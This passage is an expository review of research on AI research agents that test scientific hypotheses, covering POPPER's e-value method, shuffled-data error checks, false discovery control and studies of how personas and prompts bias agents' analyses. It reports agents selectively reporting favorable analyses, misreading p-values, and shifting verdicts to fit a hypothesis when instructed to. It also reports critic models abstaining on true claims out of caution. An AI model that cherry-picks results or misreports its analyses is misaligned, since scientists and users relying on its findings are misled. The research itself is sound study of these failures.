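| 2 | Correlated activity of ZAP70 and pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Variants that affect both ZAP70 activity and the pathway | None (failed) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Rare variants in ZAP70 linked to related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The final product of the e-values is 30.78, so POPPER rejected the main null hypothesis. Huang and colleagues report no e-value for the failed third round, but their total matches only if that round is assigned a p-value of 1. Skipping the round would have given about 61.

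Counting a failure as an e-value of 0.5 is the safer choice because the formula can't produce a lower value. The conference version warns that ignoring failed rounds can invalidate the result if failures are related to what the test would have shown. For example, an agent's code might crash more often when a gene has few recorded variants, and those genes might be the ones with no effect.

Multiplying e-values has less statistical power than older methods. Fisher's combined test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, would give the three completed rounds a joint p-value of about 0.0004, whereas an e-value of 31 corresponds to a p-value of 0.03. But Fisher's test is valid only if the p-values are independent and the number of rounds is fixed in advance.

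### The experiment with shuffled data

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. TargetVal supplied hypotheses about genes that regulate either of two immune proteins, interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. It combined 22 biological tables with about 85 million records. Its true hypotheses came from a laboratory screen that switched genes on and off in human immune cells.

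The POPPER paper created false hypotheses by shuffling the values in the data columns, which breaks any link between the columns, and counted how often each method still validated a hypothesis. POPPER ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with at most three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on the biology tasks.

| Method | Error: DiscoveryBench | Error: interleukin-2 | Error: interferon-gamma | Power (same order) |
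|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Fisher's combined test instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74%, 80%, 65% |
| Evidence estimated by the model itself | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43%, 19%, 36% |
| One coding agent with no error control | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38%, 1%, 2% |

POPPER was the only one of these methods that kept the error rate near or below 10% and still found more than half of the true hypotheses on every task. The coding agent made few errors on the biology tasks because it validated almost nothing.

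POPPER's error control depended as much on the choice of model as on the statistics. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER validated 84% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses but also 78% of the false ones. With OpenAI's o1, it validated only 3.1% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses and 9.1% of the false hypotheses on DiscoveryBench. These models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with current models.

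### Why 10% is too high

POPPER's error rate of about 10% was close to its 10% target, but it should have been much lower. If all p-values were valid and independent, and POPPER converted them as in the ZAP70 example, the product of the converted values would reach 10 in only about 1% of runs with three tests and 1.8% of runs with five. The measured rate was about ten times as high with three tests and nearly five times as high with five.

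At least one of the first two conditions must therefore have failed often, even on shuffled data. Reusing data could explain part of the gap. If every test in a run returned the same p-value, the error rates would be 5% with three tests and 10% with five. Invalid p-values or faulty tests must account for much of the rest, at least on DiscoveryBench. The total error rate stayed near the target because the method is very conservative when its conditions hold, which left a margin for these failures. The theorem does not guarantee this margin, and it was too small with the smaller model.

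The results for Fisher's test fit this explanation. Checking the test after every round would reject 18% of true nulls within three tests and 22% within five, even with valid p-values. These rates roughly match the biology results, but the 31% on DiscoveryBench is well above them.

In one false positive on an interleukin-2 task, the approved plan was to check whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and turned their score into a highly significant p-value, which is not evidence about interleukin-2. The relevance checker could not catch the mistake because it reviews the proposal before the agent writes any code. Shuffling does not prevent such mistakes either, since a shuffled column of scores still contains the same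 large values.

### Comparison with experts and analysis of failures

Nine computational biologists each tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses, nine true and nine false in total, with the same data. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. According to Jin's slides, the experts and POPPER each validated six of the nine true hypotheses, while one wrongly validated one false hypothesis and the other two. A single error in nine is compatible with a true error rate from under 1% to 48%, so the comparison is much better evidence of POPPER's speed than of its accuracy.

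Huang and colleagues also had o1 classify 128 failed runs and checked 30 of the labels by hand. The most common problem, in 35.9% of failures, was misreading a p-value, which includes overlooking a test's assumptions or failing to notice that the p-value was invalid. Another 28.1% involved tests too weak to settle the question, 17.2% involved a sub-null that did not follow from the main null, and 8.6% involved faulty code. Invented data or results appeared in only one run, and the researchers saw no signs of deliberate p-hacking.

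Newer agents still produce invalid p-values. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks in which an agent receives a scientific question and a real dataset and must choose a test, compute the p-value and draw a conclusion. In one task on whether tumors with more mutations also contain a higher share of cancer cells, GPT-5.4 identified several extreme outliers but fitted a straight line anyway. The outliers made the result highly significant, whereas a rank-based test found no significant association. POPPER would have multiplied the p-value from the straight-line fit into its accumulated evidence like any other.

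Miao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on simulated tasks with known answers, and it outperformed GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on P-Bench. This suggests that training can make the second condition more realistic. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, makes the same distinction between the two skills, noting that computing a p-value is now automatic but judging whether the test is appropriate is not.

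### Real data are a harder null

Shuffled columns are an easy null to reject because shuffling removes every association, including the many in real data that are unrelated to the hypothesis. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I et al., 2026) gives an example from speeches in the US Congress. An earlier method had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker. But the phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, so the effect reverses when the majority changes. A test would still find a strong association in the original data and none in the shuffled data.

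A similar case in biology would be a gene that is active in the same cells as interleukin-2 but does not regulate it. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so two such tests give a product of 25, well above the threshold. Lowering α would not solve the problem, because a larger dataset makes a real but irrelevant correlation more significant. A harder experiment would use the original tables, along with genes that the laboratory screen found to have no effect.

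On real data, the first condition depends largely on the relevance checker's judgment. Its scoring guide covers strength of evidence, mechanistic connection and predictive value, and a test can score well on all three even if the main null does not imply the sub-null. The checker gave the GRAP2 correlation a score of 0.8 despite noting that correlation does not prove causation. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposals with the same guide and considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with 85% for the checker. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.55.

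Even if only one approved test in ten breaks the first condition and returns a tiny p-value, a series of five tests will validate a false hypothesis about 41% of the time.

Error rates measured on shuffled data also don't reflect the risk from memorization, because any results the model memorized no longer hold after shuffling. TargetVal draws on well-known public databases, and the DiscoveryBench hypotheses come from published papers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training on these datasets could lead to severe p-hacking, and they recommend datasets less likely to appear in training data.

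Laboratory experiments would make both conditions easier to meet. If ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, switching it off should leave interleukin-2 production unchanged, so the sub-null follows almost directly from the main null. The data would also be new. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, accept that POPPER shows this kind of automated testing is feasible, but object that all its experiments are analyses of existing databases and that nobody has yet connected it to a laboratory.

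### Testing the hypothesis itself

Fa and Culjak also want agents to look for ways in which a claim could fail, such as confounding, biased selection or measurement error, and to run the checks most likely to refute it. This is closer to Karl Popper's idea than rejecting a null is. A similar method in *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) requires the agent to pair each explanation with a next experiment and a predicted result, worded so that a different result would refute the explanation. The method keeps POPPER's practice of screening tests in advance but replaces the e-values with a count of contradictions. Evidence can therefore refute an explanation, whereas POPPER can only fail to validate a hypothesis, but counting contradictions does not limit the error rate.

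Sengupta and colleagues object that POPPER needs the relevant variables to exist already, whereas many datasets consist of raw text or images. Their system, ExperiGen, creates variables as it goes, such as whether an argument cites a source. It tests a hypothesis, refines it based on the result and tests it again, up to a fixed maximum number of tests. It accepts a version only if its p-value is below the usual threshold divided by that maximum. As in other adaptive analyses, correcting for the number of tests may not be enough.

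Data scientists who reviewed ExperiGen's output judged fewer than 5% of its discoveries to be false, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods, but they had no known answers to check their judgments against. In a live experiment with a consumer brand, Sengupta and colleagues also tested generated hypotheses about what makes people sign up through an online form. They report an effect of +344%, with a p-value below one in a million. This is stronger evidence than the reviewers' judgments because the data were new.

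### From one hypothesis to a list

POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately, so most of its discoveries can still be false if few of the hypotheses it tests are true. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, with the error rate and power it had on interferon-gamma. It would validate about 30 true hypotheses and 81 false ones, so 73% of its discoveries would be false.

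Huang and colleagues suggest applying e-BH to the final e-values but did not test this. POPPER would need a different stopping rule, because it stops testing a hypothesis once the product of its e-values reaches 10. With 1,000 hypotheses and a false discovery rate of 0.10, a hypothesis with an e-value of 10 would count as a discovery only if all the others had e-values at least that high. The ZAP70 hypothesis, with an e-value of 31, would count only if at least 325 hypotheses had e-values that high.

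A laboratory that expects about 50 discoveries should let the agent continue until the product reaches 200. For ZAP70, one more round with a p-value below 0.006 would be enough, if the agent can find a relevant dataset it has not used. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the same running product with e-BH to test many hypotheses about how AI models behave. Running out of data is less of a problem there, because an agent can always query the model again.

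## How often agents report patterns that are not there

POPPER's error rate of about 10% came from a null-data run, in which researchers remove the effect from the data, run the whole pipeline and count how often it still reports an effect. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that science needs such counts more than ever, because AI can now produce convincing results with almost no effort. Training makes language models more likely to produce text that people find plausible, whether or not it is true. A convincing report is therefore strong evidence only if such reports are rare when the effect is absent.

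### What a convincing result is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a convincing result when the effect is real divided by its probability when there is no effect. Multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by this ratio gives its odds after a convincing result. In their running example, a convincing result occurs 90% of the time when the effect is real and 2% of the time when there is no effect, so the ratio is 45.

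Suppose an agent tries 20 independent analyses and reports only the best one. If there is no effect, the probability that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The ratio falls to 2.7, and it could not exceed about 3 even if a real effect always looked convincing. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them true, the share of discoveries that are false would rise from 30% to 88%. With 35 or more analyses, a convincing result is more likely than not even when there is no effect.

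"Phantom evidence" is the gap between how strong the evidence seems and how strong it is. A generator's typical outputs cover a much smaller range than all the possible ones, so convincing outputs turn up far more often than a reader may assume. A reader who thinks of a detailed output as one of a million possible ones may treat a good match as a one-in-a-million coincidence. In the example, that would make the ratio 900,000 instead of 2.7.

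Better prose, sharper figures and the approval of a second model that sees only the report add no information about the effect, which comes only from the original data. A long series of successes is weaker evidence than it seems if the successes share a model and a method. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, any number of them counts for no more than about ten independent successes.

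A null-data run has to include every step at which the pipeline selects something, such as a subgroup, a test or the result to report. In the example, a control that covered only a single analysis would give an error rate of 2% instead of the true 33%. Measuring the rate also takes many runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 null-data runs with no false report, and ruling out a rate above 2% takes 149 such runs.

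The numbers in the running example are illustrative, and Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. They also warn that removing an effect without changing anything else in the data can be hard.

### Agents on data with no effect

Measured error rates can be much higher than 5%. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) tested four research agents on simulated financial returns. In 80 datasets where nothing predicted the returns, the agents reported a successful predictor in 36%, 16%, 42% and 40% of cases. All four produced more false positives than a standard statistical test with a correction for multiple testing. Even at the lowest rate, 16%, an agent that tested the 1,000 hypotheses in the earlier example would report about 152 false discoveries and at most 50 true ones.

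An agent that reports effects more readily will also detect more real ones, even if it is no better at telling them from noise. The study therefore loosened the standard test until its false-positive rate matched the agent's, then compared how often each detected a weak real predictor. If the agent did no better than the loosened test, it was only more willing to report effects.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's answers on real and shuffled versions of 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs published datasets with research questions. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). For each question, it ran 100 times on the real data and 100 times on data with every column shuffled independently. In both cases, the researchers also varied details that should not matter, for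 example by adding irrelevant columns, hiding the column names or telling the agent to expect a yes.

A dataset passes the Yes check if the agent's average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. It passes the Overlap check if the distributions of answers on real and shuffled data overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means they are identical.

| Question | Average, real data | Average, shuffled data | Overlap | Checks passed |
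|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 70 | 7 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 94 | 27 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned soccer players get more red cards? | 64 | 23 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 53 | 30 | 0.10 | Both |
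| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 56 | 17 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location decide contests between capuchin monkeys? | 30 | 25 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 28 | 21 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 21 | 25 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 21 | 30 | 0.75 | Neither |
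| Does children's reliance on the majority vary with culture and age? | 34 | 32 | 0.84 | Neither |

On shuffled data, the average answer was always a no, but some runs still gave a strong yes. Rewolinski and colleagues read the analyses from those runs and found that the agent had either misinterpreted statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. On the real data, at least one run gave a yes for every question, including the six that failed a check. A user who ran the agent only once could therefore have gotten a yes to any of the questions.

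*OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research agent whose work must pass checks written in ordinary code. Selective reporting was the main problem here too, accounting for two thirds of the rejections over 36 runs. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and presented a non-significant one as a finding. Only one rejection concerned the source of a reported number, so the agent seems to have rarely invented results.

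Agents are poor judges of how reliable an analysis is. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent read each analysis and predict how often repeating the analysis would give a more positive answer. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequencies on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

The question about schools shows that the Overlap check has a weakness too. The averages on real and shuffled data differed by 39 points, compared with 24 for mortgages, so the agent clearly responded to something in the data. The schools dataset failed because the answers varied more from run to run. Rewolinski and colleagues take this as a sign that the conclusion may not be grounded in the data, but it could equally mean that the answer depends on how the agent analyzes the data.

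A more serious limitation is that all 100 runs on the real data use the same dataset. If that dataset contains a strong pattern that arose by chance, the agent will find it in most of these runs and rarely in the shuffled ones, so the dataset will pass both checks. Adding runs makes the result of the Yes check more statistically significant but provides no further evidence that the pattern exists outside this dataset.

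Null-data runs can provide an ordinary p-value instead. Suppose a researcher runs the agent once on the real data and 99 times on copies with only the outcome column shuffled. If the outcome is unrelated to the other columns, all 100 datasets are exchangeable, so the real one has at most a 1% chance of scoring higher than all the others. If it does score highest, the p-value is 0.01, which accounts for any selection during the run, however many tests the agent tried. This p-value is not valid if the model was trained on the real dataset or its published results, which is possible for BLADE.

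### Retesting what agents discover

Runs on null data measure errors where no effect exists. Madras and colleagues instead retested the patterns that agents reported in a real system. Their agents look for patterns in the behavior of generative models, such as an image model drawing right-handed people disproportionately often or a language model writing longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers tried five approaches in which the agent itself decides what counts as a discovery.

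Each discovery was checked with 100 new queries, and a p-value was computed from the results. The p-values of false discoveries should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them exceed 0.5, while those of real patterns rarely do. Doubling the share of all p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the share of discoveries that are false.

Madras and colleagues reported false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 for these approaches, and rates on individual tasks ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. The table gives averages for the text and image tasks, first for the agent alone and then with e-BH as a final filter.

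| Approach | Text: alone | Text: with e-BH | Images: alone | Images: with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about its own behavior | 93% | 1% | 67% | 19% |
| Send queries from a fixed list of topics | 70% | 2% | 67% | 7% |
| Send each query several times | 63% | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Adapt queries to look for unusual cases | 45% | 0% | 51% | 10% |
| Investigate adaptively and keep a research log | 27% | 2% | 53% | 10% |

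For the filtered versions, the agent spent half its queries on the search, and the researchers used the other half to test its hypotheses on new outputs. This brought most of the rates to the 10% target or below. The researchers suspect the exceptions came from hypotheses whose wording did not allow a proper test. The filter also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average.

### Letting the number of hypotheses adapt

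Part of that loss occurs because e-BH needs a limit on the number of hypotheses before the search begins. Suppose the budget allows 40 hypotheses, but the agent tests only ten of them thoroughly and five show strong effects. At level 0.10, each of the five needs an e-value of 80 if the limit is 40, but would need only 20 if the limit were ten.

Counting only the hypotheses tested so far is unsafe when the results influence when the agent stops. Suppose every hypothesis is false, and the agent stops as soon as its newest e-value is at least ten times the number of hypotheses tested so far, which is enough for one discovery. The chance of reaching this threshold can be 10% for the first hypothesis, 5% for the second, 3.3% for the third and so on. Over 40 independent hypotheses, the chance of a false discovery can reach 35%, even though every e-value is valid.

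Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, makes it safe to use the actual number by imposing two restrictions:

1. **A cap on testing.** The agent stops testing a hypothesis once its running product of e-values reaches a fixed cap, or after a fixed number of rounds. In the experiments with generative models, the cap was 50 and the limit was three rounds.
2. **Coarse feedback.** When the agent chooses what to test next, it knows only which band each e-value is in, such as below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50. It does not see the outputs of the model under study.

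The results can then influence the number of hypotheses only through the bands. Once the bands are known, the exact e-value of a true null carries no further information about that number, so a version of the e-BH proof still works. The remaining risk is that a true null reaches the cap. Running e-BH at level α with the actual number of hypotheses gives an FDR of at most

α*E* + *KP*,

where *E* is the highest average e-value of true nulls that stay below the cap, *K* is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows, and *P* is the probability that a true null reaches the cap. For typical settings at a level of 0.05, this limit is between 0.046 and 0.11. The researcher can lower the level used in e-BH to bring the limit back to the target.

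DISCO also makes two assumptions about the data. First, the distribution of p-values under the null is known, so the researcher can calculate *E* and *P*. Second, each output of the model under study depends only on the current query, which is true of a fixed model but not of one that learns from earlier queries.

The experiments used a less strict version of the guarantee, calculated after the search. It limits the FDR to 10% in runs where no true null reaches the cap, which should be about 97% of them. Even if every discovery in the other 3% of runs were false, the overall FDR would be at most about 13%.

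DISCO found 7.1 true patterns per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar adaptive search that used e-BH with a fixed maximum found 4.4 and 4.1. Both methods had an estimated FDR of at most 1%. Hiding the exact e-values from the agent did not seem to handicap it. On the text tasks, the version with three bands found 8.9 true patterns, compared with 5.3 for a version that showed the exact e-values and had a weaker adjustment for the number of hypotheses.

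A simpler rule, which accepts any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10, did about as well as DISCO. It found 7.9 and 5.9 true patterns, also with an estimated FDR of 1%. The rule probably did this well because many of the hypotheses it tested were true. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the rule exceeded the target FDR and DISCO did not.

A pattern counted as "true" here if it had a p-value of 0.05 or less on the 100 new queries. About 5% of false patterns would pass this test, and some small real effects would fail it. Madras and colleagues also caution that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompts used to test it.

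### Critics that abstain

A pipeline can use agents as critics, as Fa and Culjak recommend, instead of a statistical filter. The benchmark *Propose, Critique, Falsify* suggests that criticism alone is unreliable. It compares five language models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgments of scientific novelty.

Pipelines with critics rejected or withheld many more true claims, because the models often answered "uncertain" to avoid a mistake. The false discovery rate (FDR) was undefined in many conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had an FDR of 0.75. Having a model repeatedly refine its own work increased the FDR for every model in the benchmark.

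An FDR means little without the power, which is the share of true claims a system accepts. Under the usual definition, a run with no discoveries counts as zero, so a system that always abstains has an FDR of zero. Suppose two pipelines each judge 100 claims, of which 50 are true. One accepts 40 true claims and 10 false ones, so 20% of its discoveries are false. The other accepts two true claims and no false ones, so none of its discoveries are false, but it misses 48 of the 50 true claims.

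A high FDR can be equally hard to interpret. A system that accepts every claim has an FDR equal to the share of false claims in the test, whatever its ability. GPT-5.4's FDR of 0.75 is what a system would be expected to get by accepting everything in a set where three quarters of the claims are false. If only a quarter were false, the same behavior would give an FDR of 0.25. A benchmark therefore needs to report how many true claims and how many false claims a system accepts, and how often it abstains.

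### What each experiment can establish

| Design | What it can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | How often the pipeline reports an effect when no relationship exists | Power, and errors caused by real but irrelevant relationships |
| Synthetic data with known effects | Both the error rate and power | Problems in real data that the simulation leaves out |
| Retesting on new data | The share of reported discoveries that fail to replicate | Real effects that the agent never reported, and biases that recur in the new data |

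An error rate measured on shuffled data is different from the false discovery rate (FDR), which also depends on statistical power and the base rate of true hypotheses, neither of which can be estimated from shuffled data.

Shuffling the data exposes an agent that ignores the data and repeats a published answer, because the agent will give the same answer on the shuffled version. But as with POPPER, shuffling does not expose an agent that tests for a pattern it remembers from the dataset.

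Shuffled columns are an easy null to beat, so Rewolinski and colleagues also tried a stricter comparison, using artificial outcomes in which the other columns explained 1% of the variation. Under this comparison, the questions about red cards and mortgages no longer passed both checks. In a large dataset, an effect that small can be statistically significant but too weak to matter.

Researchers can also keep the real measurements and change only which ones they compare. *When AI Does Science* (2025) used this approach to check three radiation biology findings by Kosmos, an AI research system. It compared the genes in Kosmos's hypotheses with random gene sets of the same size from the same data. One finding was well supported, one remained uncertain and one was false.

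This comparison preserves more of the biology than shuffling does, but it treats genes as interchangeable when those in the same pathway tend to vary together. Suppose 20 genes in a pathway have correlations of 0.1 with one another, while randomly chosen genes are uncorrelated. The pathway's average then varies by chance about 1.7 times as much as the average of a random set, so a test that should reject 5% of true nulls would reject about 25%. Matching the random sets on correlation as well as size would reduce this error.

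Synthetic data avoid such problems because the researchers decide which effects exist. In Rewolinski and colleagues' simulations, all 11 datasets failed both checks when the outcome was pure noise, and the agent's answers generally became more positive as the signal grew. But simulated data contain confounders, outliers and measurement errors only if someone adds them, so an agent that does well on clean simulations may still be misled by hospital records.

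Retesting on new data does not require simulating the world, but it cannot correct a mistaken interpretation. If a gene is active in the same cells as interleukin-2 but does not regulate it, the two will be correlated in the next sample too.

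## How agents choose among defensible analyses

Even with good data, researchers have to decide how to analyze them. One of the BLADE questions is whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the answers of 29 research teams that had used the same data to study this question. As Allen and Peterson (2026) recount in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). The teams had chosen different control variables and statistical models, and neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread.

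Suppose a study requires choices of outcome, exposure measure, sample, control variables and statistical model, with three reasonable options for each. That allows 243 analyses. If there is no effect and every test is valid, about 12 of them will be significant at the 0.05 level on average. If a paper reports one of those 12, with a p-value of 0.03, readers can't tell how many other analyses the researchers tried.

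Researchers call a deliberate search for such a result p-hacking. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described an unintentional version, the "garden of forking paths", in which an analyst runs a single test but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. Agents make both much easier because they can run hundreds of analyses in an hour. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed had adopted such agents in their work.

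### Agents with opposed beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's stated beliefs affect which analysis it reports. They used four questions on which researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, they wrote two short personas describing scientists with opposing beliefs. Both personas ended with the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

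Each agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran ten rounds of ten analyses, with access to all its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 analyses as its main finding. There were 20 agents for each combination of persona and question, or 160 in all. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, less than two cents per analysis.

On all four questions, agents with opposed personas reported different effects, in the direction of their personas' beliefs. For immigration, the agents could be compared with 42 human research teams with known views that had analyzed the same survey data. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, and those of the agents by 0.020, 72% as much. The gap in Z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

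The 72% figure may come from comparing estimates in different units. The agents estimated how much the probability of supporting welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Miao and colleagues quote a human estimate of −0.35, which on that scale would mean that the probability falls by 35 percentage points for each one-point rise in immigrants' share. Another study of the same human data describes the estimates as standardized. The gap between the agents does not depend on this comparison.

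In the first round, agents with the two personas obtained nearly identical results. The gap grew as the agents chose what to try next, and again when they picked one analysis to report. For example, two agents found nearly the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as consistent evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Pro-immigration agents also had about twice the odds of measuring immigration by yearly flows instead of by the number of immigrants already in the country. Yearly flows tended to give positive estimates, while the number of immigrants tended to give negative ones.

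The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real link to welfare attitudes. The personas still differed by 0.008, about two fifths of the gap on the real data.

### What reviewers noticed

A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed a summary of each reported analysis and looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposed personas. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the analyses, three people to each, without knowing that agents had produced them. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

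These reviews show that a reader of the final report would seldom object to it, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. Individual reviewers passed only 69% of the analyses on average and often disagreed with one another. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). If it passed 86% of this sample, that is the agreement expected by chance if its verdicts were unrelated to the majority's.

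### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often other datasets would give a result this extreme. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which keeps the data fixed and asks how often other reasonable analyses would. If *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set, the m-value of a reported result *t* is

*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

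For example, if 1% of the reference analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02.

Agentic Bootstrap builds the reference set as follows:

1. A language model writes opposed personas and a neutral one for the question.
2. Several agents with each persona analyze the data and log every analysis, including those they don't report.
3. A reviewing model removes analyses with major errors.
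4. The results of the remaining analyses form the reference distribution.

For the immigration question, 60 agents produced more than 6,000 analyses for about $100, and 4,392 passed review. About 71% of these gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data can support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect sizes spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis.

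The researchers then computed m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If those analyses were random draws from the reference set, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05 and 1% would have one below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

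The comparison among significant results adds little beyond the difference between 13.5% and 5%, because every result outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 is significant.

### What the m-value assumes

The m-value can detect an extensive search. If a researcher runs 100 independent analyses from the reference distribution and reports the most positive result, that result's m-value will be below 0.05 about 92% of the time. With ten analyses, this happens only 22% of the time.

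But a small m-value is evidence of selection only if an honest researcher's analysis would be a random draw from the reference set. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, give reason to doubt that it would be. They ran agents without a persona on the same immigration question and compared the results with those of 20 of the 73 teams in the original human study. About 19% of the human analyses found a significantly positive effect, compared with 4% of those by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many positive human results would therefore look extreme against a reference set of Claude Code's analyses, even if nobody had selected them.

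Miao and colleagues note that about 80% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents also used. When they rebuilt the reference set with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the m-values ranked the human results in nearly the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either agent resembles human researchers. Alizadeh and colleagues compared analyses on 174 detailed choices and found that the two agents' analyses resembled each other more than either agent's resembled the human ones. An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, lists 32 choices that appear in the human analyses but in neither agent's.

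The reference set also depends on the prompt, which required agents to vary seven kinds of choices. The set therefore includes variations that a researcher might run as a check but would never report as a main finding. Some of its analyses are also probably wrong. One human result with a Z-statistic of −12.2 had an m-value of 0.03, so about 65 of the agents' approved analyses were at least as extreme. Immigration varies only between countries and survey years, so an analysis that puts the estimate 12 standard errors from zero probably treats the roughly 152,000 respondents as independent evidence.

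The m-value also doesn't measure whether a claim is true. If nearly every analysis omits the same confounder, a false result will have a large m-value, and the result of the one analysis that adjusts for the confounder may have a small one. M-values therefore can't replace p-values in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

### Estimates and verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether prompts can bias agents. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times per prompt. The first prompt was neutral. The second began with the statement that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The third included an instruction to explore defensible analyses and select the results that best matched that hypothesis. The table shows how often the agents concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, and the average share of analyses per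 run that showed a significantly negative effect.

| Prompt | Claude Code: support | Codex: support | Claude Code: negative analyses | Codex: negative analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 19% | 23% |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 19% | 27% |
| Instruction to select | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 26% | 25% |

The stated belief had no detectable effect on the average estimate or the verdict, although 20 runs per prompt is too few to rule out a sizable effect on verdicts. The instruction to select changed Claude Code's verdict in most runs but had little effect on its estimates.

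The researchers attribute the change to missing decision rules, but writing down a rule did little to prevent it. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant, and none of those 11 runs ended in support. With the instruction to select, only eight plans stated a rule, and at least six of those eight runs must have ended in support, even if all 12 runs without a rule did too. A short program that applies the rule to the estimates would prevent an agent from ignoring the rule, but not from writing a lenient one.

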